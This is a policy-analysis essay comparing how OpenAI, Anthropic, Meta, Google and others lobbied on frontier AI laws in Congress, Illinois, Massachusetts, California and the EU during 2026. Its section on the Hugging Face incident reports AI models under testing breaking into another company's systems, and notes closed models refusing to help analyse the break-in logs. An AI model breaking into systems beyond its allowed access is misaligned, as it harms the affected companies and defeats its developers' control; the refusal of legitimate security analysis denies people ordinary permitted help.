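Anthropic's earlier record fits fairly well with the explanation that companies' positions follow from their views of AI risk. In June 2025 and again in June 2026, it opposed overriding state AI laws without a federal rule to replace them. Its draft law tests whether it would keep to those terms when it wrote the law itself.

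The draft bill did not meet Anthropic's condition for overriding state law. Anthropic had told Congress not to do so without a federal law at least as strong as its framework, a condition that The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* quoted in June. The draft does share the framework's outline, with outside evaluation, incident reports and a way to stop a model, but the spokesperson's statement that it represented the framework was misleading about its strength. Anthropic had offered legislators a range of options, and the draft generally chose the ones that were easier on developers. It left out licensing, which the framework had suggested exploring. It allowed the government to block a model only for an imminent risk, rather than a "significant" one, and did not let it stop a release because the evaluation was missing or inadequate.

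The draft also compares poorly with Amodei's essay. A manufacturer has to satisfy the aviation regulator that a new airliner is safe before it can carry passengers. Under the draft, the burden would have been on the government to persuade a judge that a model was about to cause a disaster.

Cimino defends the draft by saying that a bill has to pass. That explains why the draft included preemption, and a sincere company might well accept some preemption to get audits into federal law. It is a much less convincing explanation for the weak parts. The FRONTIER Act had been public since July, and half its sponsors were Republicans, including one who had supported the 2025 moratorium. These Republicans had already agreed to licensed verifiers and emergency orders. Anthropic might have been trying to win over senators or White House officials who thought the FRONTIER Act too strict, but Cimino did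 not name any, and starting from a weaker text is an odd way to help the stronger one.

A better defence is that Anthropic had good reason to fear the government. By October the administration had blacklisted the company and used export controls to make it withdraw two models. Mowshowitz, a critic of the draft, agreed that officials had handled the withdrawal badly and wrote that he took the risk of abuse seriously. Anthropic's safeguards also predate the withdrawal, since it published the court-order option on 10 June, two days before the export-control order. Someone can sincerely believe both that a frontier model might kill thousands of people and that a hostile official should not be able to switch off a company's products.

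But the business-model explanation accounts for two parts of the draft better than fear of the federal government does. The draft would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model, though no state had done anything like that to Anthropic. It would also let evaluators certify themselves, but licensed evaluators can also be independent of hostile officials. Any company selling access to frontier models would want a single set of rules that rarely interrupts a release, whatever its leaders believed about risk.

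The market-position explanation gains little support here. Self-certified audits would be cheap for every company, so they would do little to raise rivals' costs, and a law that made it hard to block Anthropic's models would make it equally hard to block OpenAI's.

Amodei said he had not read the draft. That weakens it as evidence of his own beliefs, but not as evidence of the company's position, because Anthropic's staff had taken the text to Congress and a spokesperson vouched for it after the leak. If the chief executive and the company's negotiators want different things, lawmakers will mostly be dealing with the negotiators. It is also a little surprising that Amodei had not read a bill on a subject he calls urgent.

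Still, Anthropic's draft was very different from the 2025 moratorium. It would have required companies to submit to outside evaluation, which SB 53 does not, and it preserved state common law on liability. It is the only such document from a major developer to have leaked so prominently. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft may have shown lawmakers better or worse drafts, but nobody outside those conversations can compare them. The leak is a reason to trust Anthropic's public terms less, and to question how far the other companies' public terms can be trusted.

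Before the leak, Anthropic's conditions on preemption looked like some of the better evidence that it would put safety above convenience. That evidence is now much weaker. The 2025 op-ed keeps more of its value as evidence, because the company took a clear side on a real proposal and the proposal failed. The June 2026 conditions required no sacrifice from Anthropic until somebody had to write them into a bill.

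### After the November elections

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a sequel to a September essay that had called for a slowdown in AI development (Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded inside the companies, and limits on the speed of development, including limits meant to prevent AI from improving itself without people in control (Amodei (2026)). Anthropic had already started working with embedded evaluators voluntarily.

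These principles go well beyond the October draft, and Cimino had said that some of the ideas were too new to put into legislative language. They may show that Amodei wants stronger rules than his lobbyists had asked for. But his June essay could have been read the same way, and the weak draft came after it. The revised bill will be a better test, especially its wording on evaluators, the power to block and the states.

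*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), published the day after the essay, reported little enthusiasm outside Anthropic for Amodei's proposals. Senators from both parties had been negotiating a separate bill, which *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) called the most likely route to action in 2026, but by September they disagreed about how far it should go.

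The FRONTIER Act went to House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Neither Obernolte nor Trahan is a senior member, and Bullock noted in July that neither seemed to have the backing of party leaders. Every bill that has not passed lapses in January 2027, when the Congress elected in November takes office. The election may have changed how many Democratic votes a preemption bill needs in the Senate, but a bill that simply cancels state laws still faces the 60-vote rule that stopped its supporters after 2025. Until Congress passes a law that overrides them, California, New York and Illinois keep their frontier laws.

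## Why do OpenAI and Anthropic back different state bills?

OpenAI and Anthropic agree about state laws more than their public quarrels suggest. Both say they would prefer a federal law, and both supported the frontier AI rule that Illinois passed in May 2026. But by August they were on opposite sides of a stricter bill in Massachusetts. OpenAI wants all states to pass the same law, while Anthropic wants each new state law to be stronger than the last.

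### Two plans for the states

OpenAI calls its plan "reverse federalism". In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (May 2026), OpenAI's Chris Lehane described it as getting several big states to "mirror each other", in effect creating the national standard that Congress had failed to pass. He took the idea from the technology industry's data privacy campaign, in which lobbyists won nearly identical laws in many states. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as gifts to the industry, particularly because they prevented people from suing over violations. Lehane said OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules, which could help reverse the public's growing opposition to AI.

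He told Politico that OpenAI had stopped resisting because California, New York and Illinois are Democratic states that tend to regulate, so the only open question was "what kind" of rules they would write. He also said that OpenAI had been particularly successful in shaping the California and New York laws through the two governors, who did not want to lose AI business. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one company had engineered his decisions.

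In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and concluded that states should leave regulation of frontier models to the federal government. In 2026 it repeated the warning but concluded that states should copy one another's laws.

Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, proposed on 15 July that the shared law should require companies to publish a safety framework with risk assessments, report serious incidents and undergo independent audits. He warned that extra provisions risked "policy creep". In particular, he did not want states to manage major national security risks or conduct highly technical reviews, which he thought federal experts could do better. The Massachusetts Senate took up its stricter text eight days later, so OpenAI did not invent these limits to oppose it.

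Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the AI laws in California, New York and Illinois already work as a national standard. Lawmakers estimate that these states account for roughly 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), and developers are unlikely to build a separate model for Illinois. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's June blueprint would also write all three into federal law.

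Anthropic's staff describe its approach consistently, though the company has no slogan for it. The Daily Herald reported that after the Illinois vote, Cesar Fernandez said the company hoped other states and the federal government would build on the legislators' work. Beauclarine Thomas, who also works on Anthropic's relations with state governments, told the Boston public broadcaster GBH that the choice was really between "state action versus no action". On this view, a state is right to go further than its neighbours.

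Both plans have drawbacks. If every state copies the first law, the compromises needed to pass it in one legislature become permanent everywhere. If every state goes further, a developer may have to satisfy several sets of examiners with different demands. A firm that wants few legal duties will naturally emphasize the second problem, but the problem is real.

### The liability shield in Illinois

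In April 2026 the two companies supported rival bills in Illinois. OpenAI backed SB 3444, a bill by Democratic Senator Bill Cunningham that would have protected developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms". Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) gives three kinds: the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, property damage of $1 billion or more, and the use of AI to make a weapon of mass destruction. The protection would have applied only to developers that published safety and transparency reports and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.

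Most of the protection came from that last condition. In an ordinary negligence case, victims have to show that a company failed to take reasonable care. Recklessness is harder to prove, because it generally means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. If a model carried out a cyberattack that killed 150 people, and its developer had skipped a test that any careful competitor would have run, a jury might well find the developer negligent. Under SB 3444, the families would still lose unless they could show that the developer knew about the risk. If the same attack had killed 90 people and done less than $1 billion of damage, the shield would not have applied, so the developer would have had less protection from lawsuits than after the worse disaster.

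The publication condition was easy to meet. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) noted that the bill had no means of enforcing the safety plans. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, called the exchange of a weak requirement for near-total protection "pretty indefensible". Weil has worked with legislators on bills that would increase developers' liability, so he already favored the opposite approach. But Anat Lior, who studies AI liability at Drexel University, also thought the bar was very low. She said a company's state of mind typically does not matter when it does something highly dangerous.

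An OpenAI spokesperson defended the bill's approach, saying it reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting the technology reach people and businesses.

Anthropic publicly opposed SB 3444 in mid-April. Fernandez called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", which was an exaggeration, since its liability shield covered only critical harms and did not protect reckless developers. Anthropic's opposition was consistent with its 2024 proposal for SB 1047, which would have made developers share liability for catastrophes. However, Anthropic had since endorsed SB 53, which had no such provision.

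Anthropic supported another bill, SB 3261, which would have made developers publish a safety and child protection plan, report incidents, and accept liability if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Child-harm liability would probably have cost OpenAI more than Anthropic. Gizmodo's *The OpenAI-Anthropic Cold War Comes to Illinois* noted that several families had already sued OpenAI for wrongful death after relatives who had talked to ChatGPT died by suicide, and suggested that these lawsuits had hastened OpenAI's efforts to limit its legal burdens. But the lawsuits don't explain its support for SB 3444 well, because a shield that began at 100 casualties would not have helped OpenAI in any of those cases.

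OpenAI backed away from SB 3444 in May. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that Lehane called the company's blanket support for the bill an oversight and said it had never supported the shield. This is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI said in April. The shield was the bill's main effect, and without it little remained except a duty to publish a plan, which nobody could enforce. A lobbyist may have endorsed the bill before anyone senior had read it closely, but the company's spokesperson defended it after news coverage had come to focus entirely on the shield.

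### The Illinois law that both companies supported

By then OpenAI had a better bill to support, SB 315. Legislators announced it on 13 May, and the Senate passed it 52 to 5 on 21 May, according to the newspaper group CNHI. OpenAI endorsed it within a week of the announcement. Anthropic says it was the first AI lab to endorse the bill. The House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

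SB 315 closely follows the California and New York laws and applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It adds a compulsory annual audit by an independent third party. Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supported the bill, told WIRED that the auditors could be big accounting firms or small research organisations that specialise in evaluating AI, such as METR.

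*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditors will check whether a company has followed its own framework. A company that promises little can therefore pass easily. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The privacy laws that Lehane took as his model also keep private citizens from enforcing them. The audits do not start until January 2028, almost 18 months after Pritzker signed. The law firm Akerman called the bill "intentionally modest".

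Even so, OpenAI accepted more in Illinois than it had to. New York had already dropped its audit requirement under industry pressure. Nathan Calvin of Encode has often fought OpenAI's lobbyists, and the company subpoenaed him in 2025 over his work on SB 53. He told Politico that he would have expected OpenAI to push for an Illinois law without audits. He thought the company's behaviour elsewhere had been haphazard, but that Illinois looked like "a deliberate reset".

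On the day of the House vote, the Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google, urged legislators to reject SB 315. By supporting it, OpenAI and Anthropic broke with much of the industry. The bill's audits were probably not a great burden on either company, because both already published safety frameworks and had a year and a half to prepare. But an auditor with access to internal records might find that a company has broken its own promises, so a company that planned to break them would have had good reason to oppose the audits.

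### Massachusetts asks outsiders to judge the models

The Massachusetts Senate went further with *Senate No. 3224* (2026), a 23 July amendment to an economic development bill. It would require a yearly compliance audit, much as in Illinois, and also independent evaluations of the models at least once every 120 days. Developers would have to publish their own risk reports at least every 180 days.

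The evaluators would independently assess each catastrophic risk and how far a company's models could automate AI research. They would also say whether they disagreed with the company's latest risk report and whether the company had redacted too much. They could see unredacted documents and the company's most capable models, and ask questions about them. They would have to publish their findings within 30 days of delivering them to the company. They could not depend financially on the company, though it could pay them market rates if no other funding existed.

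| | Illinois audit (SB 315) | Massachusetts evaluation (Senate text) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the outsider judges | Whether the company kept to its own framework and made the required disclosures | How dangerous the models are |
| How often | Every year | At least every 120 days |
| When it starts | January 2028 | January 2027, or 180 days after a developer qualifies |
| Standards for the outsider | Generally left to the market | Attorney general must publish standards and explore licensing |

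Neither check would let the state stop a model. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the findings in Massachusetts would be public, but the state could not use them to halt development. A damning evaluation would hurt a company mainly through the reactions of customers, investors and the press.

Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". The proposal shares much with the federal framework Anthropic had published in June, including the six-monthly risk reports and the possibility of a common fund to pay evaluators. This does not prove that Anthropic helped draft it, but the company was supporting a state version of its own ideas. Its endorsement was therefore less of a concession than one from a company that had never proposed outside evaluation. The evaluations would still cost Anthropic as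 much as they would cost OpenAI, and could embarrass it just as badly.

OpenAI objected in public and in letters. Donnie Fowler, its head of US state policy, told Ryan that the evaluations would slow the release of cybersecurity models that might protect against the dangers lawmakers feared. He compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection that checks the brake lights and windscreen wipers, and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. He added that inconsistency between states causes confusion without improving safety.

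The letters went to the legislators negotiating the bill and to its main Senate backer, Barry Finegold, on 18 and 19 August. *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Massachusetts to copy Illinois and later said that the federal government should handle independent assessments. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that OpenAI warned that "fragmented oversight" would lead to a bad outcome.

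Fowler's comparison is accurate. Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes far more work than checking a company's paperwork, and three rounds a year would occupy engineers whom OpenAI would rather use elsewhere. But the amendment doesn't require companies to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, so whether releases would slow down depends on how much staff time and computing power the evaluators would need. Lehane's argument that states lack the expertise for technical reviews is also weaker than it sounds, because the bill assigns the reviews to private evaluators, not state officials. OpenAI's stronger argument is that if several states each required their own evaluations on different schedules, evaluators might spend most of their time repeating one another's work.

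Google opposed the Massachusetts proposal too. It argued that no standards for testing models exist yet, so companies could not know what the results would mean or whether they had complied. The amendment's schedule supports this complaint, because evaluations could start in January 2027, while the attorney general would have up to a year after the act took effect to develop the plan for standards. Early evaluators would have to choose their own methods. Legislators could fix that by delaying the first evaluations, a smaller change than dropping them.

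The provisions have not become law. The House passed its version of the economic development bill 148 to 2 on 8 July without any rules on frontier AI, and the Senate passed its own version on 24 July. Negotiators from the two chambers have had the bill since 30 July. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that they were still stuck on 3 December. The bill lapses unless they agree on a text and both chambers pass it by the end of the session on 5 January 2027. The AI rules also need the agreement of Governor Maura Healey, who left them out of her original proposal.

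### The Hugging Face incident and a stronger SB 53

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself. California's disclosure rules did not cover the break-in, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, even though SB 53 was meant to deal with frontier models that escape their developers' control.

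On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for behaviour that could bypass another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development. The legislative session was about to end, and Politico doubted there was time to change the law that year.

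The request came three days after OpenAI's first letter against the Massachusetts evaluations and one day after Fowler's criticism appeared in the press.

| Date, 2026 | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- |
| April | Backed SB 3444, with its liability shield |
| Mid-May | Endorsed SB 315, with annual audits |
| May | Said its blanket support for SB 3444 had been an oversight |
| 15 July | Published its list of what state laws should and should not contain |
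| Late July | Its models broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| 18–20 August | Objected to the Massachusetts evaluations |
| 21 August | Asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training |
| 9 September | Backed four more California bills and called for mandatory national rules |

The four September bills included SB 813 and AB 1405, which Newsom signed that day. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors by 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The other two bills address children's use of companion chatbots and screening against biological threats, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

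The Business Software Alliance opposed SB 813 and AB 1405 because they would give California its own auditing regime and might add to fragmentation. OpenAI had made much the same complaint about Massachusetts three weeks earlier, but it had also just asked California to depart from the standard that New York and Illinois had copied. Lehane could answer that other states can follow California's lead. Still, OpenAI seems to worry about fragmentation mostly when it dislikes the rule.

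Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days of OpenAI, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google had confirmed its models had entered real companies' systems during tests. None of the three appears to have asked California for a change like the one OpenAI wanted. Anthropic was already supporting the Massachusetts evaluations when it made its disclosure, and it kept supporting them.

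Google opposed the Massachusetts evaluations, though possibly before its own incident became public. Meta does not appear to have taken a position on any state frontier bill in response. On this comparison, OpenAI did more than Google or Meta to push for a rule in response to its own accident. Anthropic backed the stricter rule, but it did so beforehand, so it deserves credit for its earlier position and not for its response.

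### Why OpenAI changed its position

The Hugging Face incident can't have caused the whole change, because OpenAI endorsed compulsory audits about ten weeks before the break-in, and Lehane had already explained reverse federalism to Politico. The incident does explain the August request well, since that request covers little except accidents of the same kind. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run of that training on hold. The company said that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Such a response is hard to fake, although only OpenAI knows how large the costs were.

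The incident did not lead OpenAI to support outside evaluation, however. Continuous monitoring inside the company might catch a break-in that an evaluation every four months might miss, but it would leave the company to watch its own models. The Massachusetts text would have had outsiders examine a developer's most capable models, including any more powerful than those it had released. Someone worried mainly about unreleased models would have had reason to want both monitoring and outside evaluation.

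Public pressure best explains OpenAI's retreat from SB 3444. Law professors, journalists and OpenAI's closest rival had all attacked the bill's liability shield, and a bill without one was ready to replace it. Lehane told Politico that he wanted rules that would give the public confidence, and Calvin suggested that OpenAI had realised its earlier approach was not working. The pressure grew after the break-in. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose such hacks. Capitol Releases' *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026) records that on 4 September the three legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws pressed leading companies to agree on an independently verified slowdown. But OpenAI asked for monitoring and security rules as well as reporting. That was more than its victim had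 demanded, and a company that only wanted to calm the public could have stopped at disclosure.

A planned share sale is a weaker explanation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, suggested that the August request might reassure investors as well as regulators after the break-in. WIRED noted in May that AI companies were racing toward stock-market listings, and investors like to know what the law will require. But Anthropic was also planning a share sale. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that it had filed for a public offering on 1 June, and two months later it was supporting the bill that OpenAI opposed. A share sale might make both companies want to look respectable, but it can't explain why they wanted different laws. If the share sale mattered most, OpenAI would also have had reason to keep supporting a shield against claims that could bankrupt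 it.

The remaining possibility is that OpenAI wants to lock in a standard it can meet. Politico described the laws OpenAI favoured as a stable legal framework with weak enforcement and little new liability, which fits most of the record. OpenAI backed rules under which a company publishes its own framework and an auditor checks that the company has followed it. It opposed the first proposal that would have let outsiders reach their own conclusions about its models. By August OpenAI was already paying for tighter security, so a law requiring it would have cost OpenAI less than it would have cost a developer that had yet to start. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes an AI executive who thought the rules would slow smaller rivals.

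OpenAI's conduct since September fits this reading less well. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked for mandatory national requirements based on what a model can do, and he has said that a national law should include a way to pause development. Both would go beyond anything in SB 315. But Congress had not passed a frontier law, so supporting these measures has few consequences for OpenAI for now. Lehane has not said who would decide on a pause or what would trigger it.

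California may soon provide a better test of OpenAI's commitment to reverse federalism. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that after the summer's incidents Newsom told state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024. On 18 November, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the next steps toward mandatory safety standards. If California adopts standards stricter than SB 53, reverse federalism would have OpenAI ask New York and Illinois to copy them, whereas a company that only wanted to keep the 2025 standard would start talking about policy creep again.

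Anthropic's plan has already done poorly in a harder test. In July and August, Anthropic praised Massachusetts for going further than any other state. In October, while the Massachusetts provisions were still being negotiated, it was showing Congress a draft bill that would have overridden them if they had passed. Anthropic has since promised a revision that would let states set standards for evaluators, but the evaluations themselves would still be lost unless it also narrows the override.

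OpenAI and Anthropic differ most over what states should do while Congress fails to act. In Massachusetts, Anthropic was willing to let outsiders judge its models three times a year, and OpenAI was not.

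## Does a company's business model explain its position?

Under the business-model explanation, a company opposes rules that burden the way it makes and sells its models. This doesn't easily explain why OpenAI and Anthropic split over Massachusetts, since both earn most of their money by selling access to closed models that run on servers they control. The explanation should work better for companies whose businesses differ more. Meta earns most of its money from advertising and has given away many of its models, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power, and xAI sells a chatbot and an image generator to the public.

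### How one rule costs firms different amounts

An order to withdraw a dangerous model would burden some developers far more than others. When the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026, the company had to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. It presumably lost sales, but it could switch the models off and later restore them. Meta could not obey a similar order for an open-weight model. It could delete its own copy and ask hosting companies to do the same, but copies on other people's machines would keep working.

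European regulators now have powers of this kind. Since 2 August 2026 they have been able to evaluate general-purpose models, order developers to reduce a risk, and impose fines of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A closed developer can correct its model for all users at once, while an open-weight developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

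Companies also face different legal risks. Millions of people use a mass-market chatbot, including children and people in crisis, so its maker can expect more injury claims than a company that sells mainly to businesses. An open-weight developer might face claims over a version that somebody else modified. Cloud providers have to worry about rules that make them vet their customers, and an advertising company has to protect the tools its advertisers use.

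### Did Meta's lobbying follow its releases?

Meta began releasing its Llama models openly in February 2023. In 2024 it argued that California's SB 1047 would make developers stop publishing weights, an argument the business-model explanation predicts. Outside California, trade groups that represent Meta opposed New York's RAISE Act, and in July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

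Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and went far beyond the AI Act (Kroet, 2025). According to ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*, he also said this over-reach would hold back European companies that wanted to build on advanced models. A developer of closed models could have made the same complaints.

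In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model, available mainly in its own products, and by July outside developers could use a newer version through an API, which lets their software call the model on Meta's servers (Fortune, 2026). If Meta had objected to frontier rules mainly because it could not control released weights, the switch to a closed model should have softened its position.

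| Date | Meta's main releases | Meta's public position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | Llama, open-weight | Opposed SB 1047, partly to protect open models |
| July 2025 | Llama, open-weight | Refused the EU code |
| September 2025 | Llama, open-weight | Called SB 53 a "positive step" once Newsom had signed it |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark, closed | No change found |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1, closed | Signed a letter defending open weights and an EU code on labelling |
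| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, small and open-weight | Asked Washington to help American open models |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder, closed; Muse Spark Open, open-weight | No change found |

Meta's shift to a closed model does not seem to have softened its position. It made its mildest comments about a frontier rule while it still published its main models, and it signed the letter defending open weights when its best model was closed. In September 2025, the month it made those mild comments, Meta also launched a super PAC to fight AI regulation, Fast Company Middle East reported.

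This is a weak test, though, because the closed period was short. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) noted that Meta's plan to resume some open releases had been public since April, so Meta's lobbyists may have been protecting its next open model.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced the company's return to open releases in an essay on 10 August. He argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and asked the government to remove "hurdles" for American open models, including their disadvantages in training data. In *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, Nolan (2026) suggested that Meta also had a commercial reason, since its recent models had fallen short of its rivals' and openness could set it apart.

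Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) followed on 15 October. Meta gave the model extra safety training because it was releasing the weights. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) estimates that this training probably lowered the model's score on a standard capability index by only about one point. The licence requires users to follow Meta's acceptable use rules, and companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement.

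Meta says it can't take responsibility for what others do with its models, which makes the conditions it attaches to their use a little odd. But the licence gives Meta a claim only against users it can identify, criminals would ignore its terms, and Lambert expects Meta to pursue only flagrant violations.

Days before it released those weights, Meta unveiled Muse Wonder, a stronger model that it kept closed. Meta's release policy now looks fairly similar to that of OpenAI, which also has an open model alongside the closed ones it sells. A rule on open weights would still hurt Meta but would no longer threaten its best model.

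### The fight over open weights in July 2026

In mid-July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered sanctions on Chinese labs, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Officials accused the labs of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The administration was also weighing a ban on Chinese open models.

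OpenAI and Anthropic had both warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* pointed out that labs selling closed models gain when open ones face more scrutiny. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, called this a form of regulatory capture. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that the two companies had lobbied for help against distillation or Chinese open models.

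On 24 July Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and other companies published a letter asking the government not to restrict open weights. In Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the signatories admitted that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders still need models as capable as the ones attackers use. A recent case supported this argument. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), when Hugging Face tried to analyse the logs of the break-in by OpenAI's models, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so it used open models that it could run itself.

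Many of the signatories stood to gain from open models. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, noted that every new open model creates demand for Nvidia's chips, and that firms such as Replit, which builds products on other companies' models, can save money by using open ones. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud services that host open models, including Meta's. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* reported that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, although two weeks earlier Meta had begun offering one.

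Then Google and OpenAI signed, and by 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories. Google's cloud business plausibly explains why it signed, but OpenAI has no comparable business hosting other companies' models. Forlini suggested that OpenAI feared a government that decides which models companies may offer, since officials had been closely involved in an OpenAI release a few weeks before. Anthropic had more reason to fear this, because the government had taken its models off the market, yet it was the only frontier lab that did not sign.

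On 27 July, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using them would protect AI companies from competition but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He wanted tighter controls on chips going to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

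Opposing the ban went against Anthropic's commercial interest, because the ban would have removed a cheap rival from its home market. Action against distillation would help the company directly, because it has accused Chinese labs of training on Claude's outputs. Testing requirements would formally apply to all developers equally but could cost open-weight developers more. A closed developer can rely on monitoring and on blocking abusive accounts, whereas an open-weight developer has to show that the model alone is acceptable even after someone removes its safety training.

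The feature that creates that extra cost may also make open models more dangerous, so the dispute over motives is hard to settle. The tests could help Anthropic, as Sacks argues, and still be needed, as Amodei argues. Amodei left open the possibility that open models would pass, writing that tests should decide whether they pose a greater risk and mentioning research that might make them safer.

OpenAI and Anthropic made opposite decisions about the letter, but their policy positions were closer than that suggests. Neither called for a ban, and both objected to distillation by Chinese labs. Amodei agreed with much of the letter, but rejected its claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought biology might be the clearest exception, because an attacker might make a virus quickly while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute.

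### One European code, different signatures

In Europe the companies had to respond to the same text, a voluntary code of practice. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, while its chapter on safety and security is only for the few with the most advanced ones. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in early September 2026, and the table compares that list with the signatures on the open-weights letter.

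| | Signed the open-weights letter | Did not sign the letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Signed the whole EU code** | Amazon, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, ServiceNow, WRITER | AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Anthropic, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias |
| **Signed only the safety chapter** | xAI (through SpaceX, which now includes it) | |
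| **Refused the code** | Meta | |

A company that publishes its model weights won't necessarily refuse to sign the EU's code of practice. Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, signed it, though ITPro reported that the company had concerns about the law's impact. The comparison with Meta, which refused, is imperfect because a developer without one of the most advanced models can sign without taking on the duties in the safety chapter. Meta was unusual in releasing open-weight models while also trying to build the most advanced ones.

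Meta was also the only one of the six big American developers to refuse the code outright. Open weights could explain that refusal, but any trait peculiar to Meta would fit it equally well, including its poor relations with Brussels. However, Google signed despite its own trouble with European regulators.

Meta still had to comply with the law after refusing to sign. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that does not sign must demonstrate compliance by other means. The Commission also scrutinized companies that signed. In November 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Still, signing meant more than the pledge that executives of Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic made at the White House on 29 September, which had no legal force, according to Euronews' *Unlike the EU,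 Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026).

xAI's partial signature suits its business. The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* quoted the company as saying that it "supports AI safety". The chapters it rejected cover documentation and copyright, subjects close to the training-data disclosures it later fought in California. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have trade secrets too, and they signed all three chapters.

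Meta did sign another European code, on labelling AI-generated content, on 28 July 2026. The rules behind it carry the same maximum fine as the general-purpose rules, which for a company of Meta's size is 3% of annual turnover. Meta took in $56.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so at that pace the maximum would be nearly $7 billion.

Meta's advertising business helps explain why it accepted one code and not the other. More than 8 million advertisers were using its AI tools by the end of March, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026), and a recognised way to mark AI images makes it easier for them to show where an advertisement came from. Google, the other big advertising company among the six, had signed the same code four days earlier, and both complained at the time about added regulatory complexity. Their similar responses are better evidence for the business-model explanation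 than anything in Meta's record on open weights.

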